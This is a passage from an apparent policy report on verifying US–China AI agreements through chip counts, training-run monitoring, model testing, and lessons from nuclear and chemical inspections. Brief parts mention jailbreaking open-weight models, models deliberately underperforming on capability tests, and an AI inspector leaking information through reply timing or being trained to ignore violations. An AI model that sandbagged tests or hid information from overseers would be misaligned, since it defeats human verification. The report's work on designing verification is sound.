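Released models can be even more informative. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a foreign government can download a model, remove its safeguards and test it as often as it likes without the developer knowing. When CAISI's testers used a common jailbreak on three DeepSeek models in 2025, the most secure one complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Britain's AI Security Institute also tracks open-weight models, and in December 2025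 it reported that they were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

DeepSeek also published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to estimate the size of the training run. A common rule of thumb is that each token of training text takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) for every weight the model uses to process it. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That total is plausible for the number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported. A developer could invent figures that are consistent with each other, but doing so would take some care.

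American inspectors would probably learn more from walking around a Chinese data centre than Chinese inspectors would from an American one, because American sites are better documented. Chinese inspectors may learn more from visiting AI developers, because leading American companies keep their best models' weights secret, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

### Counting and locating chips

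A count of chips might proceed as follows.

1. The host declares every data centre above an agreed size and lists the types and serial numbers of its chips.
2. The inspecting state compares the list with satellite images, power estimates and sales records.
3. Inspectors visit, measure the building, and open a random sample of servers to read the chips' identifiers.
4. They seal the server cabinets and monitor the doors, so that the count stays valid after they leave.

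The inspectors need scanners, seals, cameras and a power meter. They must enter the machine halls and loading bays and see the inventory, but they do not need to look at any software.

Inspectors could open a random sample of servers instead of every one. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers. If 1% of the servers differ from the declaration, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

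Wasil and colleagues would also have inspectors visit chip factories. A factory's floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, limit how many chips it can make. Inspectors could compare this maximum with the number of chips that data centres declare.

#### What the count gives away

If each of the 100,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the host runs them at 40% of that rate for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), they perform

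100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 95 times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. The inspectors need the chip count to judge compliance, so covers and escorts cannot stop their government from using it to estimate how large a model the host could train in a season.

The loss to the host may still be small. An analyst who knew only the site's power supply might have estimated that the site held 70,000 to 150,000 chips, enough for 2.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers usually need several times more computing to build a clearly better model, so replacing this range with an exact figure would hardly change a forecast.

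Other details might be more useful to a rival. The networking equipment affects how well the chips work together, and spare power and empty racks suggest how far the host plans to expand. Serial numbers could reveal a manufacturer's total output. Allied statisticians used them in the Second World War to estimate German tank production. If chips are numbered consecutively from 1, and the highest number among 300 randomly chosen chips is 598,000, the total is probably about 600,000 (598,000 + 598,000/300). American officials would like such a figure for Huawei because it would show how well export controls are working. The host could prevent this leak by covering the serial numbers and giving the chips random identifiers for the inspections.

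#### Chips that nobody declared

The main gap is chips at sites the inspectors do not know about. If a country has a million chips and hides 10% of them, the hidden chips alone could carry out the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. Wasil and colleagues warn that chips already in circulation have no built-in means of tracking. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. The parties to a treaty would have to count these cards, limit what they can do, or accept that some AI work would escape the treaty's controls.

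### Looking for a forbidden training run

Inspectors can learn from a chip count what the host could train, but not what it is training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford University group behind the study by Harack and colleagues, notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

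Inspectors who visited only occasionally could also miss an entire training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, propose a treaty banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The 100,000 chips in the example perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would reach this limit in just under seven hours. Even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them only 29 days, so it could start and finish between quarterly visits.

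Harack and colleagues therefore rely mainly on instruments that stay in place.

1. Devices in the chips or the network equipment compute hashes of the host's data and programs. The hashes do not reveal the contents.
2. The other state receives the hashes, and the host keeps the data.
3. The host later sends the data to a neutral data centre, which both states have built and guard, and which lets neither of them read the data. Computers there check that the data match the hashes.
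4. Software that both states have approved tests whether the work broke the rules and reports only the result.

Human inspectors would examine the equipment at the start, and monitoring for tampering would continue afterward. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a related design that uses network taps so that neither state has to trust the other's chips.

None of this is ready for use between rivals. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build devices that sit outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside the chips would take several years to design and spread. Many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time involved in the network version.

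#### When a check gives no clear answer

If the system worked perfectly, the rival would learn only whether the host had complied. The most awkward leaks would probably come from checks that gave no clear answer. Harack and colleagues ask whether people should then step in. If people did, the host would have to show its code to a rival's experts or risk looking guilty. This could happen often even if unclear results were rare. A system that made 1,000 checks a day and could not decide one in 1,000 would lead to about one request a day to see the code.

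The host could ask for a delay, so that inspectors learned about a run only when its methods were less valuable to a rival. But with a three-month delay, a forbidden 90-day run could be over before they found out.

Another weakness is that training may look like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, much as it does when serving customers, so inspectors may not be able to tell the two apart from power and traffic records. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case monitoring only the largest sites would not be enough.

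### Checking tests and safeguards

Some agreements might restrict how developers build and use models, regardless of the amount of computing involved. The proposal for network taps gives examples, such as requiring that monitors be able to read a model's written reasoning. Other rules could require tests for dangerous abilities before release. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China already have rules under which developers report on their own systems, but says that such reports do not replace outside checks.

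Inspectors would first need to confirm that the model on the test machine was the one the developer used. They could compare its hash with that of the model running on the developer's servers. Then they would give the model tests that the developer had not seen. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep part of their test sets secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

To examine safeguards, inspectors would try to get forbidden answers from the model, review a sample of what the company's monitors had flagged, and talk to staff. Wasil and colleagues suggest semi-structured interviews, which would let employees raise security concerns. Inspectors would also check whether the developer had kept the promises in its *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough to use. This work could take weeks and would probably require a version of the model without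 safeguards.

#### Two sets of secrets

Checking what a model can do exposes more valuable secrets than counting chips. An inspector who sees each result from 1,000 hacking tests learns which attacks a rival's unreleased model can carry out, and their government can prepare for those attacks or try to copy them. If the inspector sees only that the total score was below an agreed limit, they learn much less but have less reason to trust the result.

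The tests also contain secrets. Questions about biological weapons could show the host what the other government's experts know and worry about. The host would also have to run a program written by its rival, and that program might be designed to copy out information other than the test results. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to show that a secret test does only what its owner claims, though they accept that these methods may never be perfect.

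#### What a passed test leaves open

Tests can more easily prove that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model might deliberately do badly, or its developer might train it to. The developer could also add abilities after the inspectors left, and its government could use another version with no safeguards.

If a model's weights are published, a rival can run most of these tests on its own computers. The developer's safeguards then matter less, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

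Governments could still compare testing methods without letting anyone in. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that sharing ways to test for dangerous new capabilities, such as the ability to discover novel pathogens, would be one of the most valuable results of US–China talks. Bessent seems to expect an exchange of this kind. It could improve both countries' tests, but neither country would know whether the other had run them. Dong goes further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, and argues for tests that third parties can repeat and cryptographic evidence about what a model did.

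### Who would inspect, and what intelligence agencies would supply

| Design | Main purpose | Who would inspect | Role of national intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres | National or international inspectors | A starting point, using satellites, trade and financial records, and informants |
| Scher and colleagues | Stop the development of superintelligence | An international technical body | Members share information with the body and can ask it to inspect suspected sites |
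| Harack and colleagues | Make a wide range of AI agreements verifiable | Both sides inspect the equipment, and machines check the computations | Checks that the other side's declarations are complete |

The proposals differ widely in how much access they require. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so the low threshold leaves a wide margin of safety. But it would also cover many universities and small companies, and inspectors who visit more sites see more unrelated work.

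Harack and colleagues say that checks that depend on people are too unreliable, and too great a security risk, to support an agreement alone. But they think governments could set up such checks comparatively quickly and run them alongside automatic ones. A first agreement would therefore probably have to rely on people counting chips, even though automatic systems might eventually reveal less.

Twelve Chinese and Western researchers published a fourth approach, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026. They first turn broad safety goals into specific, checkable claims, then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These roughly mean checks by people, by mathematical proof and by equipment. The researchers do not present a finished system, and say that arrangements both countries could accept will need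 more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. The paper shows that researchers from the two countries can agree on a framework, but it does not commit either government.

Any of these designs would need tips from intelligence agencies to find hidden chips, and those tips would create the same problems the IAEA has faced. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that governments protect and pay whistleblowers, which would make inspectors less dependent on what any one government tells them.

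### Objections and replies

One data centre may do both commercial and military work, so inspecting one kind of work would also mean inspecting the other. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for their most secret work. They advise governments to build AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, which costs little if planners decide early. They also suggest research on data centres in containers for armies that want to hide where their computers are. Inspectors could examine the containers before the army moved them to an undisclosed place, but somebody would still have to monitor them afterwards without revealing their location.

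The sceptics have a stronger case on weapons. Harack and colleagues think that even after five years of serious work, states would have only a limited ability to verify rules for AI-enabled weapons. The understanding reached in Shenzhen, the clearest commitment from the US–China talks, may be even harder to check, because an inspector would need to know whether a person had really taken part in a secret military decision.

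Sceptics also argue that AI software changes faster than governments can write rules, and American experience supports them. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). One reply is to regulate chips, which change more slowly than software. Harack and colleagues argue that chips will remain central even if AI methods change. But somebody would have to keep lowering the limits as training methods improved, and each reduction would need a new agreement or an inspectorate with the power to make it.

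*Local detours on a narrow path* raises doubts about enforcement in China, where regulators may lack the independence or power to uphold even national law. It replies that regulators can be competent and open without being independent, and notes that the IAEA already inspects sites in China alongside Chinese agencies. This precedent is useful but limited, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian sites to offer for IAEA inspection, whereas an AI treaty would have to cover the sites China most wanted to keep closed.

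Many of these objections come from the fear of losing secrets. An article in Lawfare responds that modern computing methods could let the United States and China verify a treaty without revealing private data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this is already possible on a limited scale for less sensitive computations, but would take serious investment in data centre security for the most sensitive ones. A system that protects a company from its competitors may not stop a foreign intelligence agency that has years to look for a flaw.

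Better technology would not be enough if governments did not want an agreement. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Harack and colleagues accept that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without political will.

### Finding the inspectors

According to figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, even the best-paid IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn at most about a quarter of what senior engineers at leading AI developers do. An inspectorate that paid the same rates would struggle to hire people who could recognise a disguised training run.

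An inspection body might not need many inspectors. Suppose a treaty covered 100 data centres, and a team of six spent a week at each one four times a year. That would take 2,400 working weeks, or about 57 inspectors if each worked 42 weeks a year. If preparation and reports took as much time as the visits, the body would need about 115 inspectors, slightly more than the OPCW has. Paying each inspector $1 million a year would cost $115 million, about the price of 3,800 AI chips at $30,000 each. Governments that could afford AI programmes could afford this, but they might find it harder to accept paying inspectors many times more than other international civil servants.

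Data-centre technicians can count chips and check seals, and they cost much less than leading AI researchers. The inspectorate would need researchers mainly to examine code, design tests and investigate unclear results. Companies could lend some of theirs, but an American researcher who had spent a year inspecting Chinese developers would then return to one of their competitors. A waiting period before returning would reduce the risk that the researcher shares what they learned, but the inspectorate would probably have to pay them during it.

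Inspectors could have AI agents do some of the reading, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. China and the United States would each have good reason to object if those agents ran on the other's model. Both would want to know that the model was not hiding evidence or collecting more than it reported.

A shortage of staff could also make an inspection rule meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology describes this danger in an American proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations, which would let a developer release its model if CAISI had not finished by a deadline. A treaty with a similar deadline would let a state avoid scrutiny by declaring more training runs than the inspectors had time to check.

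## Tests of how much an inspector learns, and methods for limiting it

Staged inspections provide evidence that real ones cannot, because the organisers know which objects are fake and which facts are secret. They can therefore count how many fakes the inspectors catch and how many secrets they see. The fullest public count comes from an American test in 1967.

### Field Test FT-34

In the 1960s the United States offered to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000. Each country would obtain the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons while foreign inspectors monitored the work. To find out what those inspectors might learn, the US government had its own officers act as inspectors.

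Field Test FT-34 ran from June to October 1967 at four working weapons plants. The staff presented 40 real weapons due for retirement, mixed with 32 fakes. The 26 inspectors, nearly all serving officers with some knowledge of nuclear weapons or chemistry, examined them in small teams. They then followed the parts and materials to disposal but never saw the dismantling. Classification specialists recorded every secret that came into view, whether or not the inspectors noticed it. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) compares four levels of access to the weapons, each adding to the one before.

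| Access to the weapons | Classified items exposed during the whole test | Fakes identified | Real weapons wrongly called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at, measure and weigh the outside | 34 | 3% | 15% |
| Also look through opened doors and use a Geiger counter | 41 | 40% | 10% |
| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 60 | 53% | 8% |
| Also study X-ray pictures | 112 | 62% | 5% |

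The counts include repeats, because the same secret sometimes came out at two plants. The number of distinct secrets rose from 33 at the lowest level to 60 at the highest.

Inspectors with the lowest access were correct about 49% of the time, less than the 56% they would have scored by calling every object real. Roughly six out of seven of their "fake" verdicts were wrong.

X-rays had the worst trade-off between secrets exposed and fakes identified. They raised the number of secrets exposed during the weapon inspections from 6 to 58, but the share of fakes identified rose by only nine percentage points. Opening doors and using a Geiger counter seem much better, since together they added seven secrets and identified more than a third of the fakes, but this comparison treats all secrets as equal. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1967), a staff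 memo written a month after the test, warns that this kind of access revealed extremely sensitive facts about the design of some thermonuclear weapons.

The detection rates also depend on which of the four kinds of fake the test used. The planners expected a different level of access to expose each of the first three kinds, and they expected the fourth, a converted training warhead from the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to pass every check. A government that wanted to cheat would use only its best fakes, so inspectors' success rate against it could be far below 62%.

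#### Where the secrets came from

The organisers hid nothing during the test, to see what information would leak. Inspectors worked out from empty shipping containers that some weapons used gas boosting, a way of increasing the explosive yield. The length of an antenna on one casing revealed the radar frequency of the fuze. One team picked up a tiny sample of material in a work area after the usual cleaning, and laboratory analysis exposed another secret.

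Inspectors noticed only 56% of the classified information in front of them. They had ten days' training, and a Soviet team that included weapon designers would probably have noticed more.

Better preparation could have prevented many of the leaks. The test took place in ordinary plants, but the agency also estimated how many secrets a specially designed facility would expose if it used general-purpose tools, masked the casings and blended the uranium. The estimated totals for the four levels fell to 1, 3, 5 and 59. At the third level, inspectors could therefore have used the same instruments on the weapons and learned far fewer secrets, but no building can hide what an X-ray shows inside a weapon.

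Reviewers who studied the data afterwards identified every weapon correctly only when they had complete information about its dismantling, which no team in the field had. Other experts scored how valuable the information from each level of access would be to a foreign country. The average score was 97 for the X-ray level and 445 for complete access, though a few very high scores raised the second average.

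#### Cheating in the laboratory

Atomic Energy Commission staff had doubted the test was worthwhile. The government had already decided that it did not matter whether the weapons were real, provided the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium was transferred. This was a sensible way to avoid the problem, because weighing and analysing metal reveals less than examining a bomb. But the inspectors could not reliably check the metal either.

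The inspectors analysed samples in the host's laboratories, where technicians secretly interfered with 187 of the 504 steps by swapping chemicals and remotely adjusting instruments. The inspectors caught seven of these deceptions, or 4%, mostly because equipment failed or somebody made a mistake. One technician mentioned in front of them, without realising what it implied, that an instrument part had been changed overnight. A final team of three professional scientists caught none of the 12 deceptions it faced.

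The agency called these tricks relatively unsophisticated and concluded that inspectors must have complete control of the laboratory. It did not test harassment or obstruction, and everyone involved worked for the same government or its contractors. A hostile host would probably have made the inspectors' results worse, while hostile inspectors would have tried harder to collect secrets.

### Trial inspections of chemical plants

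In the late 1980s, governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention held trial inspections at their own chemical plants. Inspectors compared production records with the equipment and stocks they saw, and some took samples. Britain also rehearsed challenge inspections at military sites. The trials helped negotiators decide how long visits should last and which records inspectors would need. They were weaker tests of detection than FT-34, because the host usually had no hidden violation for the inspectors to find. There also seems to be no public count of exposed secrets comparable to the one from FT-34.

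Samples caused particular concern because a laboratory can analyse them again years later, with better instruments and for a different purpose. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who opposed the convention, told a Senate committee in 1996 about an experiment in which her colleagues collected soil and water near factories that made rocket propellant. She said they had used commercially available instruments to work out the propellant's formula and details of the production process.

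An escort cannot prevent this kind of leak by covering machinery. The convention therefore favours analysing samples on site, where the host can watch the inspectors. That precaution and the OPCW's agreed list of chemicals make it harder to investigate an unexpected substance.

### Norway as a nuclear power

Britain and Norway began working together on warhead inspections in 2007. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so they could not use a real warhead. In exercises in 2008 and 2009, Norway played Torland, an imaginary country dismantling a nuclear bomb, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the bomb's plutonium.

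#### How managed access worked

The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the precautions in the June 2009 exercise.

1. The two sides agreed in advance where inspectors could go and what they could do. Torland checked their identities.
2. The inspectors handed over phones and watches, and guards searched them with a metal detector.
3. Torland covered sensitive objects, marked areas that inspectors could not enter, and assigned escorts.
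4. Torland supplied the equipment. Its staff took the measurements and applied the seals while the inspectors watched.
5. Inspectors wrote on numbered notepads, which Torland reviewed before releasing them.
6. The inspectors studied the approved notes and photographs in a separate office, where they could use their own computers.

Torland had to trust its escorts and covers. Because the inspectors had to rely on Torland's equipment, they needed some way to detect tampering. They put glue mixed with glitter on the seals, since a random pattern of glitter is hard to reproduce. Later they compared photographs to see whether anyone had replaced a seal.

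The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the same object had passed through the whole process, and Torland was satisfied that it had given away no secrets. But the two teams were judging their own work, and nobody tested the result by planting secrets and counting how many the inspectors found. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. Covered tools could also have concealed radioactive material that would mislead the inspectors' instruments.

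Inspectors could follow the object, but no measurement proved that it had been a nuclear bomb in the first place. Arms control specialists call this the *initialisation problem*. FT-34's inspectors had faced it too, and the Atomic Energy Commission staff thought nobody could be completely certain that a weapon was real without firing it.

#### A less helpful host

In December 2010 the two countries exchanged roles. Norwegians, some of whom had been OPCW inspectors, visited a low-security building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to offer nothing unless asked. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) describes how the visit went.

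The hosts refused to provide maps or explain how the weapon container was made. They limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, officially for safety, but partly because a small group was easier to control. The inspectors thought they would have 75 minutes in the room with the container, but the hosts had meant 75 minutes in the whole building, and changing into protective clothing used up much of that time.

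The inspectors could choose two sets of seals at random. They took one set away to break open and test, and kept watch on the other, which was to be used on the container. Both sides lost sight of this second set at times before it was used. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors left without fully understanding the building. They could not identify routes the host might use to remove nuclear material, or work out how well the seals would protect the container.

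The contrast with 2009 suggests that a secretive host can make inspections much less useful without breaking any agreement. The comparison can't show how large this effect is, because the two exercises also had different sites, teams and tasks. Both involved friendly governments that wanted the method to succeed.

Britain and the United States, both nuclear powers, held their own exercise in 2010 and 2011. Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, describe how the teams negotiated the equipment and procedures before a final visit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the exercise showed that confidence in verification "could be easily disrupted", even between close allies.

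### A box that shows only red or green

An information barrier is meant to give inspectors an answer without showing them the measurement behind it. Britain and Norway built one from a radiation detector and a simple electronic unit. The current version checks whether plutonium is weapons-grade.

1. The two sides agree on a minimum ratio between two forms of plutonium, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240.
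2. The detector records gamma rays from a closed container.
3. The electronic unit calculates the ratio and compares it with the agreed minimum.
4. A green light means pass and a red light means fail. The unit then deletes the measurement.

Britain and Norway designed the unit together from ordinary commercial parts, because the host must trust that it has no hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector that the host has not wired it to show green every time. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to replace any module, and can then take apart the one removed. After use, they can examine most modules, but not the one that processed the secret data.

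In the 2009 exercise an early version of the device worked all four times, though it was set to detect cobalt rather than plutonium. In 2012 the developers measured real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then improved the calculations. By 2015 the device could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The UK-Norway Initiative did not claim that the device could identify a weapon, and a lump of suitable plutonium on its own would also turn the light green.

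### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for inspecting warheads. It compares a warhead with a template, a weapon that the inspectors already believe is genuine.

The method sends neutrons through each object into a grid of detectors. How many get through at each point depends on the object's design, so a normal image would reveal secrets. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If 600 neutrons should get through the template at one point and 200 at another, the host loads 400 counts into the first detector and 800 into the second. After the test, these and all the other detectors show about 1,000.

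1. The host prepares two sets of detectors with identical secret starting counts.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set to put behind the template and which behind the warhead.
3. Both objects receive the same number of neutrons.
4. The inspector reads the totals. If the objects match, both sets show the same flat pattern, apart from random variation.

A host trying to pass off a fake could prepare one set to match the fake and the other to match the template. The inspector, choosing at random, would catch this half the time. Over five independent tests, the host would have a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

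The host must trust that the inspector cannot read the starting counts. It must also place both objects very precisely, because a badly placed warhead produces an uneven pattern that may reveal part of the design. The inspector must be sure that the neutron source works and that the template is real, so the initialisation problem remains. Choosing the template at random from missiles in service would help, since a country would take a great risk by arming its missiles with fakes.

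Princeton researchers tested the method in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Testing it on real warheads would be much harder because they contain radioactive material and have complicated shapes.

### Methods for AI computing

AI inspectors face a different version of the initialisation problem. Even after closely checking the record of a training run, they may not know whether that run produced the model or whether the host has left out another run.

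#### Signed records from chips

Some AI chips already contain a secret key installed at the factory. Nvidia's H100 uses its key to sign a report about its software and security settings, so a cloud customer can check them remotely. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also keep records of training.

The chip would occasionally compute a hash of the model's weights and sign it. Later, the developer would give inspectors the training history of a few selected chips, and the inspectors would check that it matched the signed hashes.

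The host has to trust that the chip records only what it should. Inspectors have to trust the manufacturer and be confident that the host cannot extract the key and sign false records. In an agreement between the United States and China, it is hard for the host to trust the chips because an American company designs many of them. It is also hard for inspectors to rule out key extraction because the host has the chips in its own building. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from supposedly protected parts of Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which the owner of a data centre always has.

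Signing is therefore commercially available, but it does not yet provide a training record that a rival state could rely on. A signed record also cannot reveal an undeclared chip.

#### Running part of the work again

Harack and colleagues propose using a jointly guarded data centre to check declared work. One way is to divide a training run into short segments and record a hash of the model at the start and end of each. Inspectors choose some segments at random, and the data centre repeats the work and compares the result with the host's record.

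If 5% of the segments are false, inspectors who check 60 have a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). In a run with 10,000 segments, they would repeat 0.6% of the work. But if the host falsified one segment, the inspectors would probably miss it.

The comparison is not always exact, because different chips can round numbers differently and small differences grow over many steps. The two sides have to agree how much difference to accept, and a cheat could try to stay within that margin. The host must also be sure that nobody can copy its model or data from the jointly guarded site, which would hold pieces of its most valuable secrets.

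Repeating declared work may also help inspectors find undeclared computing. Estimates based on a data centre's energy use are rough, partly because different work uses different amounts of energy per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that inspectors who repeat declared work on their own hardware can measure its energy use directly. This makes it harder for the host to attribute extra energy use to inefficiency. The paper's measurements compare Nvidia A100 chips of a single model, which it describes as the easiest case. A large data centre with different kinds of chip would be a harder test.

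#### Cryptographic proofs

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof of training to prove that it followed an agreed procedure without revealing its data or weights. The inspectors would need to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the host's computers. They would still need evidence that the model in use is the one the proof covers.

The main obstacle to these proofs of training is the time they take to compute. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues demonstrated one on an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Proving a single training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes, well over a thousand times as long as the step itself. If proving a large run took only a thousand times as long as training, a 29-day run would take almost 80 years to prove on the same hardware.

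*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge checks are impossible in general when they depend on an outside judgement or measurement. Faster computers would not remove this limit, which holds even if the checker has plenty of time. The paper gives the example of a company that wants to prove that a secret drug molecule passes a laboratory test. A buyer who repeats the test needs a sample and can discover the molecule's structure from it.

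This problem might arise with a rule that safeguards must be "adequate", because somebody has to judge them, but not with a rule that a training run must stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, because a program can do the calculation. Chiesa and colleagues show that if the expert or laboratory signs each answer, the developer can give a zero-knowledge proof that the signed answers support its claim. But the signer sees the secret material and could leak it or sign something false, so both states would have to agree on whom to trust.

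#### An inspector that forgets

An AI inspector could have more access than either side would give a person. Both governments would examine the model beforehand and put it on an isolated computer at the host's site. It would read code, logs and training data, then choose a verdict from a short agreed list. The host would then erase it in front of the other side's representatives. FT-34 suggested that inspectors needed complete access to be reasonably sure of their verdict. A host could give an AI inspector that access without creating a foreign expert who remembered everything.

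The host would have to trust that the model's answers could not carry hidden information, for example through longer reply times in some cases. A short list of verdicts and a fixed reply time would prevent most of this. The inspecting state has a harder problem, because the host chooses the files and could invent some, omit others, or include text written to make the model give a wrong verdict. Neither side could easily rule out that the other had trained the model to ignore certain violations.

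AI agents helped with the Hugging Face investigation, but no public test appears to have used an AI inspector between rival states. The method of FT-34 would work well for testing one. Organisers could hide known violations among honest records, count how many the model found, and have another team try to extract secrets from its verdicts.

### When small answers add up

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that directly measured how much information six limited verification tasks leaked, and then reduced the leakage. He cautions that the results do not show that a whole inspection system could protect its secrets from a hostile state. He wants tests of what an adversary could learn by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other information.

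Even a perfect information barrier is vulnerable to repeated questions. Suppose a rival knows that a training run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and may repeatedly ask whether the run exceeded a threshold of the rival's choice. If the rival always picks the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, each answer halves that range.

If the true figure is 10²⁶, the questions begin as follows.

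| Question | Threshold (FLOP) | Answer | Remaining range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | No | 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 | | | 9.96 × 10²⁵ to 1.002 × 10²⁶ |

The original range covers three powers of ten. Ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the range on a logarithmic scale, narrow it to one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equal parts. The top of the remaining range is 10^(3/1024), or about 1.007, times the bottom, so the rival knows the size of the run to within about 0.7%.

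The same method would work on the British and Norwegian box if inspectors could reset its plutonium ratio between measurements. A rival with other evidence could do as well with fewer questions. If it already knew the size of the training run to within a factor of two, perhaps from the site's electricity use, it would need only seven.

#### Fixed thresholds

A treaty can prevent this search by fixing the threshold in advance. If inspectors can ask only whether a run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, a "no" means they know it used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and a "yes" means they know it used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. Repeating the question about the same finished run gives them no new information.

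The timing of inspectors' questions has to be fixed too. If inspectors can ask every day whether an unfinished run has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and the answer changes on day 40, they can work out its average speed to within about 2.5%. Asking only at the end would protect this information, but the answer might come too late. Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model still provides information but no longer serves as a warning. Weekly checks would be a compromise, revealing the speed in this example only to within about 20%.

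Adding random errors to the answers would do little to limit what a rival learns. The rival could ask each question several times and take the most common answer, unless the system stored its first answer and repeated it each time. The errors would also produce false accusations.

#### A limited number of questions

Fixed thresholds do not remove the need for a quota, because inspectors could ask about many different things, such as the number of chips or the type of training data. A set of *n* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so a limit on questions limits what the answers can reveal. With three freely chosen questions in the example above, the rival would still be uncertain about the size of the run by a factor of 2.4.

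A limit on how much an inspector learns has to cover the whole agreement. The UK-Norway Initiative advised hosts to consider all the inspectors' requests together before giving final consent, because harmless pieces of information can become sensitive in combination. An answer of "unclear" has to count toward the limit too, because the inspector learns something from it.

Like the limit of eight opened canisters a year at Votkinsk, a yearly quota on questions about AI would force inspectors to choose. A host that knew its rival had no questions left could cheat until the next year began. Inspectors could save a few questions for suspicious cases, but each time they used one, the host would learn what they suspected.
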